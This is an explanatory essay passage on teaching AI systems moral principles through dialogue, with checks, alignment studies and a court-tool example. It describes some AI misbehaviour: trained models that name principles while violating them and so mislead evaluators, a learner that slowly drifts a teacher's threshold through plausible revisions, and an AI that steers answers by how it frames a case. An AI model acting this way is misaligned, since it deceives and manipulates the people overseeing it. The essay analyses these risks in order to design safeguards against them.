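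Ten cases are a small test, since a principle that matched only 74% of her verdicts overall would still match all ten about 5% of the time. To rule out match rates below 95% with the same confidence, the learner would need 59 cases without a miss. The cases should also include several on which rival principles give different verdicts, because otherwise almost any principle will pass.

In the second check, the teacher answers some of the old questions again weeks later, in a new order and on a questionnaire that the learner does not control. David Lewis thought that a person has not reached a real equilibrium if her theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". The teacher passes if she gives the same verdict in nine cases out of ten and has not reversed any revision that her principles depend on. Two weeks is probably too short a wait, since Lyu and colleagues'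 moral chatbots still had large effects by then. Six weeks would be better, though the check cannot detect lasting persuasion however long the wait.

People also change their answers for no particular reason, so the questionnaire should include a few cases that never came up in the dialogue and repeat them later. If she changes her mind about those as often as about the cases discussed, the dialogue probably didn't cause the changes. If she has learned a new fact in the meantime, a changed verdict is a reason to resume the dialogue rather than a sign that the learner misled her.

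For the third check, an outsider who disagrees with the principles looks for the strongest counterexample. A defence lawyer would be a good choice if neither the teacher nor the learner picked her. Suppose she describes a tool that wrongly flags 60% of innocent people in both groups. Under Amara's principle, the tool is fair because its false-alarm rates are equal. Amara can pass the check by answering that the tool is terrible but treats the groups alike, since her principle was only ever about fairness between groups. If Amara can answer only by adding a new exception, the dialogue should resume.

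Finally, the teacher explains each of her revisions without looking at the record. In an equilibrium, her beliefs must be consistent, and some must support or explain others. The earlier encyclopedia entry warns that people can declare agreement without this coherence. She passes if she gives a relevant reason for every revision and applies the same reason to a similar new case. The new case matters because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A revision she cannot explain may still be right, since Rawls did not require people to find the source of an error, but the learner should mark that verdict as unsettled.

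### Whether the system follows what it has agreed to

A teacher could pass all four checks even though the system learned something other than her principle. It might state the principle correctly in conversation, then approve an unfair tool when the court gives it a spreadsheet with no mention of false-alarm rates. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models apply stated principles to new material.

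In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs no training. A model receives a list of principles, drafts an answer and scores its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it criticises and rewrites the draft. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke bad answers, with 12 principles for one and 10 for the other. They chose principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as avoiding anthropocentrism. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. The table shows how often, on average, an answer violated a given principle when the model only saw the principles and when it also checked its draft.

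| Model | 12 principles: without and with self-check | 10 principles: without and with self-check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7%, 3.5% | 10.4%, 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3%, 13.3% | 16.9%, 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0%, 2.9% | 13.8%, 7.7% |

The self-check helped every model, but a 13.3% violation rate still means the average answer violated 1.6 of the 12 principles. The judge seems reasonably reliable, because fifty people agreed with it about violations 81% to 89% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

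Bell and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-Mini on the rewritten answers. Without seeing the principles, the trained model scored an average of 4.60 out of 5, up from 1.68 before training. Yet the self-check could produce worse results with trained models than with an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the trained models may have learned to mention the principles by name, which hid answers that broke them. A teacher might be fooled in the same way, so it is safer to test the system's verdicts than its wording.

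In a follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft, criticise and revise answers under changing lists of principles. They drew the lists from a pool of 125 principles and tested the models on 16 others. Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that followed the principles better.

| Test | Wins against the untrained model with the principles in its prompt | Wins against the untrained model prompted to criticise and revise |
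|---|---|---|
| 16 new principles | 82.5% to 94.7% | 66.8% to 86.9% |
| Medical principles | 63.0% to 90.5% | 59.9% to 86.3% |
| Financial principles | 51.5% to 82.4% | 57.2% to 80.2% |

The trained models usually did better even in fields that their training had not covered, though their lowest result in finance was no better than a tie. Part of their advantage came from revising more often, and when both versions revised, two of the five models no longer had a clear lead. In a check with 162 people, the majority chose the trained model's answer in 85% of comparisons, while the AI judge chose it in 91%.

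These results on following instructions are encouraging, but a win only means that one answer was better than another, and both could be wrong. Many of the principles concern how an answer reads, such as whether it is friendly, and the 16 new ones came from the same sources as the training set. The study tested written answers, not the behaviour of AI agents that take actions. Bell and colleagues also cannot rule out that a model's written reasoning differs from whatever produced its answer. Their method has no explicit way to tell the model which principle takes priority, a serious gap when a teacher's principles conflict.

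Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied priorities among principles in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They used two datasets in which people had chosen between two AI answers, and asked GPT-4o which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or had no bearing on the choice. When the principles agreed on an answer, people still rejected it 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Under reflective equilibrium, some of them might instead be evidence that the list of principles is wrong or incomplete.

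The researchers used the conflicts to work out how each annotator, human or AI, ranked the principles. They counted the pairs of principles that each AI and the people ranked in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. In the first dataset, two reward models, which learn to predict people's choices, differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of pairs. But the two language models trained with these reward models differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. A learner could therefore predict a teacher's choices well and still fail to pass her priorities on to the system that acts.

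That experiment used small language models and measured which of two answers the models preferred, not what they would write or do. GPT-4o made every judgment about what a principle favoured. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it went against agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but this mostly shows that its preferences matched its own judgments about the principles.

For the court, testers should give the system the held-back cases as raw files, in the form it will receive in use. They can also swap the names of the groups, which should not change its answers. The system passes if it applies the principles correctly in every case they clearly decide. This standard is stricter than the teacher's nine out of ten because the system only has to apply a rule that somebody else has settled.

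### Forty court-tool cases

Suppose the people in charge write 40 cases about different court tools. Each case gives the figures for two groups and explains what judges do when the tool flags someone. They withhold ten cases chosen at random. Amara discusses the other 30 with the learner, changes four verdicts, and arrives at a principle that fits all 30: where judges detain people because of flags, a tool is unfair if its false-alarm rates for the two groups differ by more than five percentage points.

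She then judges the ten held-back cases, and the system judges them from raw files. Six weeks later, she answers ten of the original 30 again. Here are four possible sets of results:

| Principle matches her held-back verdicts | Same verdicts after six weeks | System applies the principle correctly | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10, and she was unsure about the miss | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Stop, if she also passes the checks on counterexamples and reasons |
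| 7 of 10, and the misses have something in common | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Reopen the dialogue |
| 9 of 10, and she was unsure about the miss | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Keep the principle and retrain the system |
| 5 of 10, and the misses have nothing in common | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Give up if two further attempts also fail |

In the second row, all three misses involve a group in which fewer than 20 people had no new arrest. One false alarm changes such a group's false alarm rate by more than five percentage points, so Amara judges these tools fair even though they are unfair under her principle. She can fix the principle by requiring a gap too large to explain by chance before a tool counts as unfair. But because she used the ten cases to improve the principle, they can no longer test it, and the people in charge must write new ones.

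More dialogue would not help in the third row, since Amara's view is settled and the system has failed to learn it. In the last row, her principle does no better than a coin toss, and she has changed four of ten verdicts in six weeks. Trying again is worthwhile, but only a fixed number of times, because a principle that matches 70% of her verdicts has a 15% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten by luck. With three attempts on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once rises to 38%.

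### What to do without an equilibrium

Failure will probably be common with several teachers, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations suggest. The people in charge should choose a fallback before the dialogue starts. Otherwise anyone who likes the current tool can keep it in use by prolonging the discussion.

The most cautious fallback is for the system to act only on verdicts that all its teachers give or, if it has just one teacher, that she gives every time. It should not build a new principle from these verdicts, because the failed tests are a reason to distrust its generalisations. If it still has several candidate principles, it can sort new cases much as Buyl and colleagues sorted pairs of answers. It can act when every principle leads to the same verdict, but should leave the decision to someone else when the principles conflict or have no bearing on the case.

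For decisions about individual defendants, the fallback could be a judge with enough time to read the file. The system should give her the facts and the reasons on each side without a recommendation, since Krügel and colleagues found that even unexplained advice can sway people. This is slow, and two judges may treat similar defendants differently. If the system sends them hundreds of files a day, they will probably start approving whatever is easiest.

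Deciding whether the court should use the tool at all is different, because the decision has to be the same for everyone. An authorised body, such as a legislature or the court's oversight board, can choose between the endpoints the teachers reached. It should publish its reasons and set a date for review. Neither the learner nor the company that built it should make this choice. The learner can then teach the result to the system, but should record it as the body's decision and keep the dissenting teachers' reasons on file.

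In the months before that decision, the court can follow the one rule that Amara, Ben and Carla all accept: no judge may detain someone because of a flag alone.

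## Extending the agreed principles to cases the teachers cannot judge

Teachers can supervise the rule about flags and detention because they know what courts and cells are like. A learner that becomes more capable than its teachers will face questions on which they have no settled intuitions, such as how to share benefits with future people or among copies of one digital mind. Held-back cases can't test the learner's answers to these questions, because that test compares a principle with the teachers' verdicts, and the teachers have none to give.

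### A compensation fund and ten copies

In a hypothetical case, a court has wrongly detained two humans and one digital mind, a conscious being that runs as software. A fund has £120,000 to compensate them. Before the fund pays, the digital mind copies itself nine times, so ten digital minds now remember the detention.

Amara, Ben and Carla have taught the learner to divide compensation equally, but they have only discussed living humans. Two principles fit everything they said. One gives an equal share to each mind. The other gives an equal share to each life, so minds with a common past split one share.

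| | Equal share per mind | Equal share per life |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 12 | 3 |
| Each human receives | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| Each digital mind receives | £10,000 | £4,000 |
| May a human receive ten times as much as a digital mind? | No | Yes |

Every human has one mind and one past, so no number of human cases would reveal the difference between the two principles. The formal model would give them the same score and pick one at random.

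Each option has an argument in its favor. All ten digital minds will have to live with the memory, and it is just as painful for each of them even though nine others share it. But if the fund pays per mind, anyone who can copy herself can take most of the money by making copies the night before.

Future people raise a similar problem. Equal shares per person and equal shares per generation give the same result as long as every generation is the same size. If the next generation is ten times as large, equal shares per generation give each of its members a tenth as much.

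### Applying the principle, asking or waiting

The learner could apply whichever principle it has on record. This is quick, and the teachers can predict the result. But if the recorded principle refers to "each mind" only because the teachers were thinking of humans, the two humans would each lose £30,000 through an accident of wording.

The learner could also explain the case to the teachers and continue the dialogue. For this fund that is the best first step, since the teachers can understand copying well enough to form a view. It works less well if their view depends on how the case is described, because a learner that can predict their answer to each description then decides the verdict by choosing one. For example, Amara might favour shares per mind if the learner describes "ten survivors of wrongful detention", and shares per life if it describes "one survivor who made copies".

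The learner could instead refrain from choosing between the principles and still pay out some of the money. Under both principles each human receives at least £10,000 and each digital mind at least £4,000, so the fund can pay out £60,000 immediately and hold the rest. Few questions can be divided this way, though. For example, someone has to decide whether digital minds may copy themselves at all, which is a yes-or-no question.

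The remaining option is to predict what the teachers would say if they could reflect for longer and understood more. This prediction would draw on their values even in cases they can't follow.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the fullest version of this idea, as a goal for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

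The AI would extend this to everyone's wishes. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky suggests three provisional measures of how far to trust the result:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
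- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. She might agree at once, need years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If spread and muddle are too high, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

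Yudkowsky prefers extrapolation to a fixed list of moral principles because any list leaves out much of what people care about, and the people who write it may be wrong about the rest. An AI that followed such a list might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. He therefore treats extrapolation as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with another if people would want that on reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) restates the proposal as a system for discovering what goals people would want, instead of one that follows a particular moral theory.

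For the compensation fund, someone would first have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suggests starting with the humans alive today and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. The digital minds would then have no say in whether they count as ten, but giving each of them a say from the start would already treat them as ten.

The proposal also differs from a teaching dialogue because Yudkowsky suspects the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He thinks they should work out their own philosophies. His worry about dependence is reasonable, but without seeing the reasoning, Amara couldn't tell an accurate prediction of her views from a convenient one.

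### Why idealised reflection may have several endpoints

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He had found the view attractive, but doubts that it can provide a single authoritative answer.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny machines that reflect light in intricate patterns, but it can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. The being may have discovered something precious or gone astray, but if its values define the right answer, there is nothing independent to check them against.

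Full information may not lead to a single set of values. Someone who reads a certain novel early in the process might end up with different values from someone who reads it late. Knowing more facts also doesn't resolve a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. Carlsmith raises the same problem for the balance between principles and intuitions in reflective equilibrium. In science, the right balance is the one that best finds the truth, but we can't use that standard here because the process is supposed to determine what counts as true.

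The person could choose the kind of idealisation herself, but she may be torn about that too, and her choice might depend on something irrelevant, such as what she had for breakfast. Asking her idealised self to choose is circular. This test also rules out very little, because a person brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. In his proposal, the AI would hold back if it detected that people's extrapolated wishes diverged. He also accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable endpoints, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

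However, the AI can measure spread only across the kinds of reflection that someone has told it to consider, and choosing them involves values. Suppose a simulated Amara favours shares per mind if she thinks first about each copy's distress, but shares per life if she thinks first about minds that copy themselves for money. If the AI simulated only one of these orders, it would report that her view was clear. The formal model's results depend on starting points, which is a reason to expect such differences.

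Carlsmith thinks idealisation can still rule things out when the idealised versions of a person agree. Hardly any plausible version would want to torture cats, for example. He treats these versions as advisers whom the actual person may overrule. In the same way, the learner could tell Amara that every version of her it simulated would pay the digital minds something, but that the versions disagreed about how much, and leave the decision to her.

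### What an AI would need to extend human concepts well

In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks what an AI would need in order to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He sees philosophy partly as a way of generalising out of distribution, the machine-learning term for applying what was learned from one range of cases to a different range. In ethics there may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still care that an AI does it their way. He calls philosophy "human-like" if humans would endorse it on reflection.

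An AI must be both able and disposed to do such philosophy. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do it, though perhaps later than people need, so he worries more about their disposition. For example, a learner might know that Amara would choose shares per life after careful thought, but still pay per mind.

Carlsmith does not think the AI has to be perfect at this. He would first build AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue and help people deal with hard questions later, whereas early work on the subject often aimed for an AI that people could trust with the whole future. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without permanent damage, and an unsure AI can often just ask.

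Manipulation is his main exception. An AI that can predict how people will respond to whatever it says will constantly have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and it may not be able to ask. The situation may be too complicated or too urgent to explain, or the way the AI explains it may determine the answer. The two descriptions of the compensation fund are a mild example of the last problem.

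Carlsmith suggests training AIs on examples of people extending a concept well in a live situation, more than on academic papers. The best human judges could evaluate arguments they would not have thought of, and AI could then help them evaluate harder ones. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and see what conclusions the AIs reach. But he concedes that no experiment can check the results in ethics, so researchers can find out whether people come to agree but not whether they are right.

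The most critical reply to the essay lists five difficulties:

1. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and nothing ultimately trustworthy underlies it.
2. Human evaluations may fail when a superhuman system optimises for them.
3. Methods for supervising stronger AIs have been underwhelming so far, and philosophy may be especially hard for them.
4. An AI may seem competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of it.
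5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range, and neither seems acceptable.

The commenter fears that AIs will overtake people in most fields but lag behind in philosophy, and that it will then be too late to pause. The one narrow way out would be for the AIs to recognise this weakness and its implications. In an earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, the commenter complains that more people are visibly working on how AI draws hands than on how it reasons about philosophy.

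Another commenter warns against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, citing criticisms such as Singer's. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way. The warning applies more directly to a teaching dialogue, because a learner that knows only this method could never help its teachers find a better one. A third commenter calls a world in which the manipulation example is a real problem "absurdly dangerous", and asks whether Carlsmith thinks a pause would be ideal but impossible.

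Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that philosophy could progress quickly because it needs no contact with the physical world, that superintelligent AIs could devise ways to produce philosophically competent AI, and that AI can presumably imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. The first reason is also a drawback, because no experiments can expose philosophy's mistakes. The second works only if someone can recognise competent philosophy when the AIs produce it.

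### Fixing the endpoint or keeping it open

The teachers also have to decide whether their answer about the fund should bind the learner permanently. A permanent answer is predictable, and nobody can talk the teachers out of it later, but it also preserves their mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI that had permanently adopted their views would still be enforcing them, and he expects that people today accept practices that will horrify their successors. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

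An endpoint that stays open to revision can drift. Suppose the learner proposes raising Amara's five-point limit on the gap in false-alarm rates by half a point each year, always with a plausible reason, and she agrees each time. After 20 years the limit is 15 points, equal to the court tool's gap, so the tool no longer counts as unfair. She might have refused that change if the learner had proposed it all at once.

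If the teachers fix the endpoint, they have full authority on the day they agree to it and none afterwards, even to correct their own mistake. If they keep it open, they can always change it, but their authority means little if the learner gradually shapes what they want. Predicting their reflective views gives them less authority than either option, unless they can reject the prediction. Yudkowsky holds that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He thinks AIs call for different precautions, but the friends' rule is sensible for a learner whose teachers are available to answer.

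An open endpoint with restrictions therefore seems better than a fixed one. The learner may propose a revision, but only the teachers or their appointed successors may adopt it. They should see how it differs from both the original principle and the latest version, which would expose the rising limit in Amara's case. Stopping the learner should require less agreement than giving it new permissions, following Yudkowsky's asymmetry. Affected people and digital minds should be able to appeal, since they may have had no part in the original dialogue.

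Yudkowsky would give the programmers less control than this. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either accept or reject it. He would allow an off switch but no way to steer the AI, because a few people who steered such an AI would control everyone's future. Teachers who revise the rules of one compensation fund have much less power, so they can reasonably have both.

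The teachers should also be able to reject a proposal because they don't understand it. This will sometimes block a good idea, but otherwise they would have to trust the learner where nobody can check it. They should require more agreement to release the second £60,000 than to revise the rule, because they can change a rule back but may never recover the money.
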